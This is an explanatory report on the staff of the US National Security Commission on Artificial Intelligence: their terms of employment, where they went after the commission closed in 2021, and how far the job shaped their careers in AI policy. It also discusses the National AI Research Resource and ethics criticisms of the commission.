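# Staff jobs at the National Security Commission on AI as a route into AI policy careers

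## What was the National Security Commission on AI, and who worked for it?

The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) was a temporary advisory body that the United States Congress created in August 2018 to study what AI meant for the country's security. Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, chaired it. The commission delivered its final report in March 2021 and closed that October. Fifteen appointed commissioners approved its recommendations, while a paid staff of a few dozen people ran the organization, did the research and drafted the reports. Several staff members later held senior posts in AI and technology policy.

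### A commission of Congress

US law does not define a congressional commission, so the Congressional Research Service uses its own working definition in *Congressional Commissions* (2026). It counts temporary, independent bodies with several members that Congress created to advise or commemorate, that have at least some members appointed by legislators, and that report to Congress. By that definition, Congress has created more than 170 commissions since 1989. Most study a policy problem or investigate an event, and the rest plan anniversaries and memorials. Policy commissions can only make recommendations. Supporters argue that commissions bring in expertise Congress lacks and can spend longer on a hard subject than legislators can. Critics argue that commissions are expensive, that they let Congress hand off difficult decisions, and that decision-makers mostly ignore their recommendations.

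NSCAI meets all five conditions. Congress created it in section 1051 of the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) for fiscal year 2019, the yearly defense policy law. The American Institute of Physics (AIP) identified Representative Elise Stefanik, a New York Republican who then chaired a House subcommittee on emerging threats, as the key lawmaker behind the provision. President Trump signed the act on August 13, 2018, at Fort Drum, in Stefanik's district. The secretaries of defense and commerce appointed three of the 15 commissioners. The senior Republicans and Democrats on six congressional committees, covering the armed services, commerce and intelligence, appointed the other 12.

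Congress placed the commission "in the executive branch", but Trump (2018) objected in his *Statement on Signing the John S. McCain National Defense Authorization Act* that a body with 12 congressional appointees could not constitutionally belong to that branch, and said the administration would treat it as a separate entity. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) sued in September 2019 because the commission was meeting behind closed doors and had not handed over its records. A federal judge ruled that December that the commission was an agency under the Freedom of Information Act, and the following June that it also had to open its meetings. Much of what outsiders can learn about the staff comes from the emails and job descriptions that the commission then had to release.

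### Mandate, money and results

Congress asked the commission how the United States should advance AI to meet its defense and security needs. The commission's internal slides (NSCAI, 2020) divided this mandate into nine subjects and a catch-all, including American competitiveness, research funding, foreign investment, education, data standards, ethics, and the risks of military AI under the law of armed conflict. C4ISRNET, a trade publication on military technology, reported that the commission would start with $10 million and last 22 months, a small budget for so many subjects. Schmidt, by then a technical adviser to Google's parent company Alphabet, chaired the commission, and Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defense, was vice chair.

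The commission's first report was due in February 2019, but the commissioners did not hold their first meeting until March 11. They then split into four working groups, on research, national security applications, the workforce, and international cooperation and competition. Three special projects covered ethics, data and partnerships with industry. The initial report went to Congress on July 31 and was mostly an outline of what the commission planned to write about. Work told reporters there was "not a lot of substance" in it, according to C4ISRNET's *National security commission will offer big AI report in 2021* (2019). A fuller interim report followed in November.

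Section 1735 of the fiscal 2020 NDAA extended the commission from October 2020 to October 2021 and set March 2021 as the deadline for its final report, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia in *Electronic Privacy Information Center v. National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence* (2020). The extension moved the final report to after the presidential election and the start of a new Congress.

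During 2020, before its final report, the commission sent Congress recommendations every quarter, timed so that legislators could put them into that year's defense bill. Defense Daily's *AI Commission Urges Congress To Retain Key Recommendations* describes the commission pressing Congress to keep two of them: a committee of Pentagon and intelligence officials to guide AI priorities, and more resources for AI research at universities. A narrower recommendation concerned research jobs in Defense Department laboratories. *Legislative Roundup*, from Georgetown University's technology policy center CSET, notes that the House and Senate bills both directed the department to create at least ten of these jobs, part-time or fixed-term, for science faculty and students, with five reserved for AI and machine learning. The commissioners approved the final report on March 1, 2021.

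By the commission's own count, the fiscal 2021 NDAA included "over 19" of its recommendations. Leishman (2024), *National Security Commission on AI to Disband in October; Robert Work Quoted*, repeats that figure and says the commission published five reports; despite its date, the text of this news item was written before the commission closed. The commission had reason to count generously, and the total doesn't show how closely each provision followed the original proposal or whether legislators would have acted anyway. The general claim that some recommendations became law is better supported. MeriTalk's *Reps. Langevin, Stefanik Incorporating AI Recommendations, Growing Workforce in FY 2022 NDAA* also reported that the 2021 act included some of them, and that the two leaders of the responsible House subcommittee wanted more in the next one. Even if the commission's count is too high, this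 is a good record for an advisory commission.

### The people on the staff

The final report ends with NSCAI's *Staff List*, which names 44 staff members and lists 23 interns separately. Yll Bajraktari was executive director. The other four executives were Michael Gable (chief of staff), Angela Ponmakha (operations), Michael Lueptow (general counsel) and Tara Rigler (strategy and communications). Nearly two thirds of the staff worked in research and analysis.

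NSCAI's staff grew after its *Interim Report* (2019), which names 34 people in an appendix without sorting them by department. All 34 also appear in the final list, 30 as staff and four as interns.

| Group in the final report | Already named in November 2019 | Named in the final report, March 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Executive staff | 5 | 5 |
| Legislative affairs | 2 | 2 |
| Senior advisors | 2 | 2 |
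| Research and analysis | 18 | 29 |
| Operations and legal | 3 | 6 |
| **All staff** | **30** | **44** |
| Interns | 4 | 23 |

The leadership was in place by the end of the first year, and 11 of the 14 later arrivals were researchers. The final staff list probably names everyone who had ever served, because the lists show no departures in 16 months, which would be surprising in an organization that borrowed many of its people. If so, the commission never had 44 staff members at once, and the lists cannot show who left early.

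The commission also drew on outside experts, who did not hold staff jobs. The interim report lists 16 advisers, including the political scientists Michael Horowitz and Amy Zegart, and the final report lists all 16 among 59 outside contributors. Someone whose résumé mentions work "with" the commission may have been one of these experts rather than a staff member.

Neither list shows who employed each person. The best evidence for that is a status update that Bajraktari emailed to the commissioners on September 3, 2019, now in the same file of released records as NSCAI's *US vs China in AI Research* (2020). The office then had 29 people: 17 direct hires, 11 detailees (government employees on loan from other agencies) and one intern. Excluding the intern, about two in five of the staff were on loan. Another 15 part-time experts, whom the government classes as special government employees, were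 on call. The commission was also arranging to bring in Lucas Kunce, a Marine who had just published an article on military AI in the *New York Times*, through his reserve duty. He is on neither staff list.

No comparable breakdown exists for 2021, but the final list includes three people with military ranks, an Army lieutenant colonel, a Navy captain and an Air Force colonel. In *Letter from the Executive Director*, Bajraktari thanked agencies for lending civilian and military personnel, and added that many of the full-time staff had "stepped away from important jobs" to join. The staff were therefore mostly experienced, and a fair number came from government jobs.

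Released job papers indicate the rank of some NSCAI staff posts. NSCAI's *Position Designation Record* (2020) puts the director of research and analysis at GS-13, the thirteenth of 15 grades on the General Schedule, the main federal pay scale for white-collar work. The general counsel's post was equivalent to the Senior Executive Service, the top managers above that scale. The research director also had to be eligible for access to highly classified intelligence, which required the most thorough standard federal background investigation. Someone who already held a clearance from an earlier government job could presumably start sooner.

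### The terms of employment

Section 1051 made the commission a "temporary organization", a category with its own employment rules in section 3161 of Title 5 of the U.S. Code. Congress or the president can create a temporary organization to carry out a specific study for up to three years, though NSCAI lasted a few weeks longer because Congress extended it. The rules let the head of the organization hire quickly, and they give some employees much more protection than others when it closes.

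The head may appoint people in the numbers and with the skills the work requires, and need not follow the usual rules for classifying federal jobs. An appointment can last up to three years, and regulations allow an extension of up to two more. The jobs are in the excepted service, the part of the civil service that hires outside the normal competitive process. The time limit hardly mattered at NSCAI, because a researcher who joined in the spring of 2019 for the full three years would have had an appointment lasting into 2022, after the commission had closed.

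The executive director and others at executive level can earn up to the top basic rate of the Senior Executive Service. Everyone else can earn up to the top of GS-15, but the head can apply the executive limit to a senior position he or she decides is exceptional. Both limits include the extra pay that federal workers receive in expensive areas such as Washington. Actual pay can be lower, as it is for the research director at GS-13. Staff get the benefits of temporary federal employees, even if they stay three years.

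The head can also ask any department or agency to lend staff, an arrangement called a detail. The agency may refuse. If it agrees, the detail is "nonreimbursable", meaning the home agency keeps paying the salary and the commission doesn't pay it back. The commission started with $10 million, so having 11 staff on other agencies' payrolls helped considerably. Section 3161 also lets the commission hire experts paid by the day and accept unpaid volunteers. It must supervise the volunteers, who are subject to federal conflict-of-interest law.

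Finally there are return rights, which belong to career civil servants who leave their agency and take an appointment with the temporary organization. Such a person can go back to the old job, or to one of like seniority, status and pay, on these conditions:

- The employee held a career or career-conditional appointment, or the equivalent, before moving. (Career-conditional is the status of permanent employees in their first years of service.)
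- The head of the home agency consented to the move.
- The employee is not leaving the temporary organization because of misconduct, neglect of duty or malfeasance.
- The employee applies at least 30 days before the job ends or the organization closes, whichever comes first.

The last condition required employees to apply at least 30 days before their job ended. For an employee who stayed until NSCAI closed on October 1, 2021, the last day to apply was September 1. For one whose job ended on June 30, it was May 31. Anyone who missed the deadline lost the right, and section 3161 makes no exception for people who learn late that their job is ending.

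### What closure meant

Congress had set the commission's closing date in 2019, so the closure can't have surprised anyone on the staff. But it affected them differently, as three typical cases show.

An analyst on detail from the Defense Department remained a Defense Department employee throughout, and went back when the loan ended without having to apply or going without pay. The only risk was that the analyst's old office had changed in the meantime, or had no particular use for what the analyst had learned. The military officers on the staff were probably in much the same position, since the armed services would decide their next posting.

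A career civil servant who had transferred was nearly as safe, provided that the agency had consented to the transfer at the start and the employee applied to return at the end. Federal employees who move to a lower-graded job can sometimes keep their former grade or pay for a while, but section 3161 rules this out for people who exercise return rights. Someone who left an agency as a GS-13 and earned a GS-15 salary at the commission could count on only GS-13 pay after returning. Returning was optional, so a transferred employee could look for something better in the spring and summer of 2021 and still have a job to fall back on.

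An outside hire from a think tank, law firm or technology company had no such fallback. The appointment ended with the commission, and section 3161 gave no right to another federal job. Staying in government required a new appointment, which generally meant applying alongside everyone else unless earlier federal service helped. An outside hire could also leave government, perhaps for the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), the non-profit that Schmidt founded that same October to continue the commission's work.

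The number of people in each group in October 2021 is unknown. The 17 direct hires of September 2019 may well have included some transferred civil servants, because the commission would also have appointed anyone who transferred. The count of 11 detailees is more certain, so at least 11 of the 28 staff members in September 2019 had a government job to go back to. A later government title on one of their résumés may simply mean that they returned to it.

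## Where did the staff go after the commission closed?

At least 20 of the 44 people on the staff list, including all five executives, later worked for SCSP, Schmidt's successor to the commission. At least six of the 44 held government posts after the commission, and five of those six also worked for SCSP at some point. The exception, Chris McGuire, helped run technology policy at the National Security Council, the president's staff for foreign and defense policy. Twenty people could not be traced. Most of them were researchers, and some may have done very well.

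### The successor organization

Schmidt announced the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP) on October 5, 2021, four days after the commission closed. Its purpose, according to SCSP's *Dr. Eric Schmidt announces Special Competitive Studies Project* (2021), was to recommend ways to keep the United States competitive as AI and other technologies changed its security, economy and society. Schmidt became chair and Bajraktari chief executive. Bajraktari later told senators that he and Schmidt had founded SCSP and were continuing the commission's work. Robert Work, the commission's vice chair, joined the board, as did Nadia Schadlow, a former deputy national security adviser who had been an outside contributor to the commission.

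SCSP's founders modeled it on the Special Studies Project, which Nelson Rockefeller launched in 1956, with Henry Kissinger in charge, to work out what the country should do about the Cold War. Kissinger endorsed the new version. SCSP covered a wider subject than the commission had. Its *Mid-Decade Challenges to National Competitiveness* (2022) describes six panels, on technology platforms, the economy, society, foreign policy, defense and intelligence, and calls getting AI right "only the beginning". Most of the new jobs therefore required more than knowledge of AI.

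Unlike the commission, SCSP is privately funded. In 2022 it described itself as a private foundation, a type of charity that usually depends on one donor or family, and as a subsidiary of another private foundation, the Schmidt Innovation Fund. Miller (2021) reported in *As National AI Panel Shuts Down, New Think Tank Emerges* that Schmidt was putting in his own money. The launch announcement does not include an amount.

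Some of the staff gave up secure jobs to join SCSP. Rama Elluru, who worked on responsible AI and intellectual property, had come to the commission on detail from the US Patent and Trademark Office, where she was an administrative patent judge. She could have gone back but went to SCSP instead.

### Who moved to SCSP

SCSP's 2022 report ends with a list of everyone who contributed to it, and the organization also publishes a staff page. Comparing both with the commission's list gives these numbers:

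| Group at the commission | On the commission's list | SCSP staff, September 2022 | SCSP staff, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive staff | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Legislative affairs | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Senior advisors | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Research and analysis | 29 | 5 | 3 |
| Operations and legal | 6 | 4 | 3 |
| **All staff** | **44** | **17** | **13** |

Most of the people who managed the commission went on to SCSP, but most of those who did its research did not. Miller wrote in October 2021 that "the team that created its 756-page report" would continue. Within a year, 12 of the 15 people from outside the research department were at SCSP, compared with five of the 29 researchers. SCSP then had 39 staff, not counting research assistants, and 17 of them were former commission employees. On the six panels, which did the policy work, only five of the 24 staff came from the commission.

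The difference has several plausible explanations. A manager who had already built one organization for Schmidt and Bajraktari was an obvious choice to build another. Detailees could return to their agencies, and the researchers may have had better offers. SCSP also needed people who knew economics, intelligence and foreign policy, and it may have preferred to recruit them elsewhere.

Eleven staff members seem to have gone directly from the commission to SCSP, since their biographies put the commission immediately before SCSP or mention nothing in between. They are Bajraktari, the other four executives (Michael Gable, Angela Ponmakha, Michael Lueptow and Tara Rigler), Brandon McKee from legislative affairs, the researchers Elluru and Joe Wang, and Chelsea Holt, Sarah Johnson and Jamie Tomberlin from operations and legal. Rigler was already the press contact on the day of the launch. Four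 more, Seth Center, Charles Howell, Robert Nelson and Jennifer Sheehan, were at SCSP by September 2022, but it is unclear whether they had other jobs first. Two researchers, Justin Lynch and PJ Maykish, spent part of 2021 at the White House before joining.

Jenilee Keefe Singer and Ryan Carpenter are not on the 2022 list, so they arrived at SCSP later. According to SCSP's *Who We Are*, Keefe Singer, formerly the commission's director of legislative affairs, came from the Commerce Department, where her jobs included senior AI policy adviser at the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which develops technical standards. Carpenter, a researcher, came from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence and is now a special adviser. Their cases suggest that former commission staff could still get jobs at SCSP more than a year after the commission closed.

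In May 2026 SCSP still listed 15 of the 44. By August Holt and Maykish had left, leaving 13 if Bajraktari, the chief executive in May, was still in the post. SCSP had about 45 staff by then, so the share who came from the commission had fallen below a third. Most of those who stayed have moved up. Gable, who was chief of staff at the commission, is now chief operating officer. Wang went from senior adviser to vice president for global affairs, and Tomberlin from operations specialist to senior director for operations.

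### Interns and junior staff

Five of the commission's 23 interns also appear in SCSP's 2022 report. Ariana Orne and Katie Stolarczyk were on SCSP's staff, and Richard Altieri, Shaantam Chawla and Aristotle Vainikos were research assistants there. The other 18 interns are untraced. Christie Lawrence, who had been a full member of the commission's research staff, was also a research assistant at SCSP.

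Stolarczyk's career is the best documented of these. She began as a research intern on the commission's workforce team and also worked there as an operations and management analyst. The final report still lists her as an intern, so she probably became an analyst in the commission's last months. If so, the list of 44 omits at least one person who later joined the staff. At SCSP she was special assistant to the chief executive, then an associate director on the economy panel, and then a project coordinator. She held that last job in August 2026, by then under the name Katie Fiergang.

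The three former interns who became research assistants were not on SCSP's staff in 2026. Other research assistants from 2022 rose there, including Channing Lee, who had not worked at the commission and was a director by August 2026. For a junior person, getting into SCSP may have mattered more than having been at the commission.

### The count of destinations

The table below covers 43 people. It leaves out one researcher, Tess deBlanc-Knowles, whose career comes up later. "First known post" means the earliest job after the commission that appears in a public biography or staff list.

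| Destination | First known post | Latest known post |
|---|---|---|
| SCSP staff, including research assistants | 16 | 19 |
| Government | 5 | 1 |
| Other think tank | 0 | 1 |
| Company | 0 | 0 |
| Military post, or known return to home agency | 0 | 0 |
| Adviser to SCSP, main job unknown | 2 | 2 |
| Not traced | 20 | 20 |
| **Total** | **43** | **43** |

Thirteen of the 19 people whose latest known post is at SCSP were still there in August 2026. The other six (Holt, Howell, Lawrence, Lynch, Maykish and Nelson) have left, and their next jobs are unknown. The first column counts Center under SCSP because his post there is the earliest with a date, though he may have gone to the State Department first. The two advisers are the researchers Michael Garris and Kevin McGinnis.

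These figures exaggerate SCSP's importance. SCSP publishes the names of its staff and advisers, so anyone who went there is easy to find, and 22 of the 23 people traced appear on one of its lists. The zeros are also misleading, because other moves are harder to trace. Most of the detailees presumably returned to their agencies, but civil servants who do so seldom get a public biography. It would also be odd if nobody had joined a technology company.

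Eighteen of the 20 untraced people were researchers, including Raina Davis, Matthew Gentzel, Paul Lekas and Olivia Zetter. SCSP thanked Lekas in 2022 as one of several hundred outsiders who had helped with its report, which shows that he was still in touch with former colleagues but not where he worked.

By this count, 20 of the 44 joined SCSP. Eighteen, including Lawrence, were working there in September 2022 or had contributed to its first report, and Keefe Singer and Carpenter came later. Anyone who joined and left between 2022 and 2026 would add to the total. The SCSP figure is still more reliable than the rest of the count, and the number who held government posts is only a minimum.

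### From the commission to the White House

At least three researchers took White House jobs within about two years of the final report. Lynch's case is the clearest because Lynch (2023) gives a month for every move. He joined the commission from the staff of the House Armed Services Committee in May 2019 and left in March 2021, the month of the final report. That same month he became a policy adviser at the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, working on AI education and the AI workforce. He had researched training and education, among other subjects, at the commission.

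The White House job lasted only until September. In October he joined SCSP, then in its first month, as senior director for defense and stayed for two years. In May 2023 he also became a non-resident fellow at the Atlantic Council, a think tank.

Lynch left the commission's staff almost seven months before it closed, when the main work was done and a new administration was filling jobs. Anyone who stayed until it closed in October would have been looking for work after many of those jobs had been filled.

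Maykish, an Air Force colonel, led the commission's classified research from 2019 to 2021. He then went to the National Security Council, where, according to SCSP, he set up its work on technology competition with China. By the end of 2021 he had joined SCSP, where he became vice president for strategy.

McGuire stayed in government longest. He now works at the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank. According to its biography of him, *Chris McGuire*, he was deputy senior director for technology and national security at the National Security Council from 2022 to 2024. In that role, he coordinated government policy on AI, semiconductors and technology competition with China, and helped manage the directorate responsible for emerging technologies.

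Much of the job concerned export controls, which require companies to get a license before selling certain products abroad. The Biden administration used them to limit China's access to advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. McGuire also worked on restrictions on American investment in Chinese technology, and on the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, which reviews foreign purchases of American companies for security risks. His biography says he "crafted and implemented" this whole strategy. That is generous, since several agencies shape such rules and the Commerce Department issues the export controls, but the post was clearly senior.

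It isn't clear what McGuire did between the commission and 2022. He was a career official who also served as a senior adviser at the State Department and the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and one or both jobs may fill the gap. He seems to have stayed in government after leaving the National Security Council. When CFR announced his appointment, it described a career under "three presidents and four administrations", which probably means Obama, Trump, Biden and Trump again.

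He is now a senior fellow for China and emerging technologies, and journalists often seek his comments. CFR lists 14 interviews or quotations in outside media between November 17 and 24, 2026, most of them about a scandal over how products from Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, reached China.

McGuire, Lynch and Elluru all held the title of director of research and analysis at the commission, a title that many organizations give only to a department head. One such post was also graded GS-13, which suits an experienced analyst. "Director" on a former staff member's résumé therefore does not imply that the person ran the research department.

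### Seth Center and the State Department's technology office

Seth Center was a senior adviser at the commission and led the writing of its final report, according to Constellation Research's *Seth Center*. He was later a senior adviser at the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP). He also served on the Policy Planning Staff, the secretary of state's in-house strategy group, where he helped develop the State Department's approach to cyberspace and emerging technology.

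The State Department opened an Office of the Special Envoy for Critical and Emerging Technology in January 2023. The National's *US State Department looks to bolster tech diplomacy* (2023) linked the opening to growing competition with China. Secretary of State Antony Blinken had proposed the office in October 2021, the month the commission closed. It was meant to be the department's center of expertise on AI, biotechnology, advanced computing and quantum technology, and to deal with other governments on these technologies.

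Center became deputy envoy and was responsible for building the office, according to FedScoop's *State Department launches special envoy focused on diplomacy and emerging tech*. He reported to the deputy secretary of state through Nate Fick, the ambassador for cyberspace and digital policy. Fick had advised SCSP in 2022, so the two may already have known each other. Center later led the office as acting special envoy.

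The envoy's office lasted less than three years. In April 2025 Marco Rubio, Blinken's successor, announced a reorganization of the whole department, and AIP reported rumors that the office would merge with another unit. The layoffs came that July, a date inferred from Newhouse (2026), *A year after State layoffs, ex-feds say US is paying the price*. FedScoop reported that the cuts in the envoy's office surprised people, unlike those in a science office that expected to close. The department fired all five civil servants in the envoy's office, three people familiar with the matter told Cybersecurity Dive. Newhouse describes a bill that would make it easier for dismissed Foreign Service officers to return, but the five belonged to the civil service, a separate personnel system.

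By December 2025 the office no longer existed, at least under that name. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, called it the "former" office when announcing new staff (CNAS, 2025). One of the new hires was Daniel Remler, who had led the office's work on AI policy and helped write the department's first strategy for technology diplomacy. It is unclear what job Center took next or whether he was still at the State Department when the layoffs came.

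## How much did the commission job contribute to these careers?

The commission job probably helped people who were new to AI the most, because it gave them a subject to specialize in. It helped those who already held senior national security posts less. Nearly half the staff went on to SCSP, and most of those jobs clearly came from the commission, since SCSP was its successor. It is harder to tell whether the commission job led to the government jobs. In the clearest case, that of researcher Tess deBlanc-Knowles, it may have led to her later jobs or been one more step in a career that was already going well.

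### The work

According to NSCAI's job description, a director of research and analysis spent most of their time on research and writing. The director had "considerable autonomy" in collecting and analyzing data, writing sections of the reports and keeping the commission's leaders informed. The analysis then went to a writer and a senior writer, so researchers did not decide the final wording.

The commission's staff had to cover many subjects. NSCAI's *First Quarter Recommendations* (2020) dealt with research funding, the Defense Department, the government workforce, computer chips and 5G, allies, and ethics, and had a classified annex on foreign threats. NSCAI's October *Interim Report and Third Quarter Recommendations* (2020) contained 66 proposals, some as specific as continued support for the Navy's community college. Researchers had to find out how such programs worked and what they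 cost. For instance, the commission argued for doubling federal spending on non-defense AI research by citing $185 million of highly rated proposals that the National Science Foundation (NSF), a major funder of university research, could not pay for in 2018. It also suggested how much more each agency should get.

Both memos include draft legislation, with about 20 pages of it in the October memo. A note in the March memo calls the draft the "Commission staff's best effort" and leaves the final wording to Congress. The general counsel's job included leading this legislative work and dealing with congressional staff, which is practice that few policy jobs outside Congress offer.

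The staff also met useful people. The commission received more than 100 briefings in its first year, according to EPIC, the privacy group that sued it. Emails that EPIC (2021) obtained through the lawsuit show that Schmidt sent staff members detailed comments on what a report should cover, including the risk of losing access to chips made overseas. Other emails released to EPIC (2020) include a proposal to extend the commission so that it could spend December 2020 to March 2021 "socializing our report" with the incoming administration. The timing suited anyone who hoped to work there, and Justin Lynch moved to the White House in March 2021.

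A think tank analyst could get much of the same experience, though they would rarely see classified intelligence. But think tanks usually put analysts' names on their work. The commission's March memo opens with the names of the 15 commissioners and credits the draft bills only to "staff", so staff who worked on it would have needed colleagues to confirm what they had done.

### The National AI Research Resource

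In 2020, much AI research needed more computing power and data than most universities could afford. The commission's March memo proposed a National AI Research Resource, which would give researchers and students shared computing, government data and technical support. A task force led by NSF and the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy would plan it within 180 days. A five-year pilot would follow, with $25 million for the first year. A footnote in the memo cites a similar call that 22 universities, led by Stanford, published the same month.

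Congress ordered the task force in the fiscal 2021 NDAA, which became law on January 1, 2021. The definition of the resource in the U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade* matches the staff's draft word for word, except that Congress dropped "cloud-based". Congress also kept the staff's definition of "ownership" and much of the list of features. But it was more cautious than the commission: it told the task force to investigate first whether the resource was feasible and advisable, gave it about 18 months, and left out the pilot. Even so, the shared wording is much better evidence of influence than the commission's own count of its successes.

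The task force started in June 2021, according to the White House's *The Biden Administration Launches the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource Task Force* (2021). Its first co-chair from the White House was Lynne Parker, founding director of the National AI Initiative Office. DeBlanc-Knowles took over in August 2022, after the interim report came out in May, and co-chaired for only the last five months or so. The final report, the NAIRR Task Force's *Strengthening and Democratizing the U.S. Artificial Intelligence Innovation Ecosystem* (2023), came out in January. It estimated the cost at $2.6 billion over six years and included a draft bill. A House bill in the current U.S. Congress repeats some of that draft's findings almost word for word.

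After the commission, deBlanc-Knowles joined NSF, which lent her to the White House as a senior policy adviser in Parker's office, according to *Tess deBlanc-Knowles*, a biography from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. She worked at the White House for a little over two years, probably from 2021, and also led work on the government's AI research plan and a strategy for sharing data while protecting privacy. On December 12, 2023, she became special assistant for AI to NSF's director. NSF put her in charge of its work on President Biden's executive order on AI.

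Early in 2024 NSF launched a pilot of the research resource with other federal agencies and 19 industry organizations. DeBlanc-Knowles, a former commission researcher, discussed it publicly in GovCIO's *How NSF is Expanding Access to Research to Advance AI Innovation*, four years after the commission proposed the resource. She now runs the technology programs at the Atlantic Council, a think tank where she was chief of staff before she joined the commission. She may have got her current job as much through old colleagues as through her work on AI.

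The staff's wording became law, and a former staff member later helped lead the body the law created. It isn't clear from these dates whether she wrote the proposal, and none of her biographies credits her with it. By August 2022 she had also been working in Parker's office, probably for about a year, which made her an obvious successor. None of the other three people who co-chaired the task force had been on the commission's staff. But its members included Andrew Moore, one of the commissioners, and Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, who had co-written the universities' proposal, so earlier involvement with the idea may have helped people get onto the task force.

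An example chosen after the fact can also mislead. The commission had 44 staff and made 66 proposals in October 2020 alone, so at least one staff member might well have ended up working on something it had proposed, even if the job had done nothing for anyone's career.

The wording of the task force's draft bill is weak evidence for the opposite view. The task force presented the bill as its "best efforts to capture its recommendations in legislative text", which is very close to the note on the commission's draft. This may just be how people introduce draft bills, but deBlanc-Knowles could also have brought the habit with her from the commission.

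Her earlier career is better evidence that the job mattered. She had worked at US Special Operations Command and in the Pentagon office for countering weapons of mass destruction, and her degrees are in international studies and security studies. The commission job is the first AI job listed in her public biographies, and every later job they list has involved AI or technology policy. The White House probably would not have put someone with no AI experience in charge of AI research policy, and she seems to have gained that experience at the commission.

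### Staff who were already doing well

The commission may have hired people who would have found good jobs anyway. Yll Bajraktari had already been chief of staff to the National Security Advisor, according to SCSP. Among the other executives, Michael Gable had run operations for the Defense Innovation Board, a Pentagon advisory body that Schmidt also chaired, and Angela Ponmakha had been chief of staff at the Defense Innovation Unit, which helps the military buy commercial technology. Michael Lueptow had been a chief counsel on a Senate committee, and Tara Rigler already belonged to the Senior Executive Service.

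The table compares six people from different levels of the staff. For most of them, the earlier posts come from SCSP's biographies.

| Person | Earlier work | Work at the commission | Next known employer | Main change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bajraktari | Chief of staff to the National Security Advisor | Executive director | SCSP | From general security policy to technology |
| Gable | Director of operations, Defense Innovation Board | Chief of staff | SCSP | Similar work in a larger role |
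| Joe Wang | National Security Council staff, Europe and Russia | Senior adviser | SCSP | Technology added to foreign policy |
| Rama Elluru | Patent judge | Responsible AI and intellectual property | SCSP | AI governance added to patent law |
| deBlanc-Knowles | Defense posts and think tank management | Research and analysis | NSF | New field |
| Katie Stolarczyk | Intern at a terrorism research center | Intern, then analyst | SCSP | First staff jobs |

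It is hard to call the commission job a promotion for the senior people. Wang had been deputy senior director for Europe and Russia at the National Security Council before he joined. Chris McGuire reached the same rank there, on the technology side, only after the commission. He reportedly came from nuclear arms control, so he seems to have both changed fields and moved up. So the same job on the same research team could be a step up for one person and a sideways move for another.

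Elluru's case is in between. She already had a computer science degree and more than 20 years of experience in intellectual property law, both relevant to AI. At the commission she also worked on responsible AI, and her current title at SCSP covers governance as well as intellectual property. She could probably have moved into AI policy directly from the patent office, but the commission let her do it while on loan from a secure job.

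The commission had shorter careers to judge when it hired junior staff, so selection should explain less of their later careers. Stolarczyk probably would not have become special assistant to SCSP's chief executive without having worked for Bajraktari. But most people in their twenties get promoted if they stay in work, and most of the interns have not been traced.

The commission may have both picked capable people and taught them something useful. Separating these effects would require comparing its staff with similar people who were turned down or who declined an offer. Ability alone would not explain why deBlanc-Knowles and McGuire moved from weapons work to AI.

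### Missing people and a growing field

The known careers are also a poor sample. Counting deBlanc-Knowles, at least seven of the 44 staff (16 percent) held government posts after the commission. If all 20 untraced people did too, the figure would be 61 percent. That range is too wide for a useful estimate of a staff member's odds of getting a government job afterward.

The missing cases could include failures as well as successes, since someone who left AI policy after a long job search has little reason to advertise having worked at NSCAI. The known cases show which jobs former staff could get, but not how often they got them.

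Demand for AI expertise also rose after 2021, which helped everyone in the field. The law that created the task force set up a national advisory committee and the White House office where deBlanc-Knowles worked (U.S. Code, *National Artificial Intelligence Initiative*, 2020). Her later NSF post mostly involved carrying out the 2023 executive order. People who had never worked at the commission took many of the new jobs, and some of its former staff would surely have moved into AI without working there.

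Still, growing demand made early experience more valuable. Someone who had spent two years on AI policy by March 2021 was ahead of most of the people who would soon want to work on it. Part of the benefit therefore came from working on AI at the right time, whether at the commission or elsewhere. The commission also created a little of the demand, since the idea for the task force came from both the commission and Stanford.

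### The costs

The most predictable drawback was the fixed end date, which mattered mainly to outside hires. Many staff solved this problem by joining SCSP, but that meant relying on Schmidt a second time. EPIC's *Playing Both Sides AI Policy* calls SCSP a "privatized version of the AI Commission". Staff who went there worked with colleagues they knew, but they made fewer new contacts than they would have elsewhere, and their employer depended on one donor's interest in the subject.

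PYMNTS's *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt Emerges as Leader on AI Policy* summarizes a report that Schmidt's philanthropic initiative, Schmidt Futures, indirectly paid the salaries of some employees in the White House science office, where Lynch and deBlanc-Knowles worked. DeBlanc-Knowles was on loan from NSF, so the government presumably paid her, but the arrangement could still make outsiders wonder about anyone who had worked for both Schmidt and the science office.

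Several commissioners had business interests in what the staff were writing about. They included the chief executives of Oracle and Amazon Web Services and senior figures from Microsoft and Google's cloud division. All four companies sell cloud computing, and the staff's draft bill described the research resource as a "cloud-based system". The commission said that using existing services would avoid the cost of building a government data center. That is reasonable, but the proposal could also have brought business to companies whose executives were approving it.

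Schmidt drew the most criticism. An October 2022 CNBC article, later carried by Common Dreams (2024), reported that he made a handful of direct investments in AI start-ups while he chaired the commission. Walter Shaub, a former head of the federal ethics office, called this "absolutely a conflict of interest". CNBC found no indication that Schmidt had broken any ethics rule or law, and noted that the commission was designed as an advisory group of people from industry. Congress wanted their expertise, although it brought conflicts of interest.

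Another complaint, from the watchdog group Tech Transparency Project, involved the staff directly. It described a request for the commission's help in finding people for Schmidt to meet privately in China. As a special government employee, Schmidt was not allowed to use staff time for personal purposes. The group called this a potential ethical concern and did not establish a violation, but such a request from the chairman puts an employee in an awkward position.

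EPIC objected that the public could not attend any of the five full meetings the commission held between March 2019 and January 2020. In the lawsuit, the commission argued that it could not be subject both to the Freedom of Information Act and to the Federal Advisory Committee Act, the law that requires open meetings. Judge Trevor McFadden disagreed, calling the two sets of duties "complementary, not conflicting". By February 2021 the commission had handed over 14 batches of records. The two sides settled in July 2021 (EPIC, 2021), and Schmidt's 38-page financial disclosure stayed secret.

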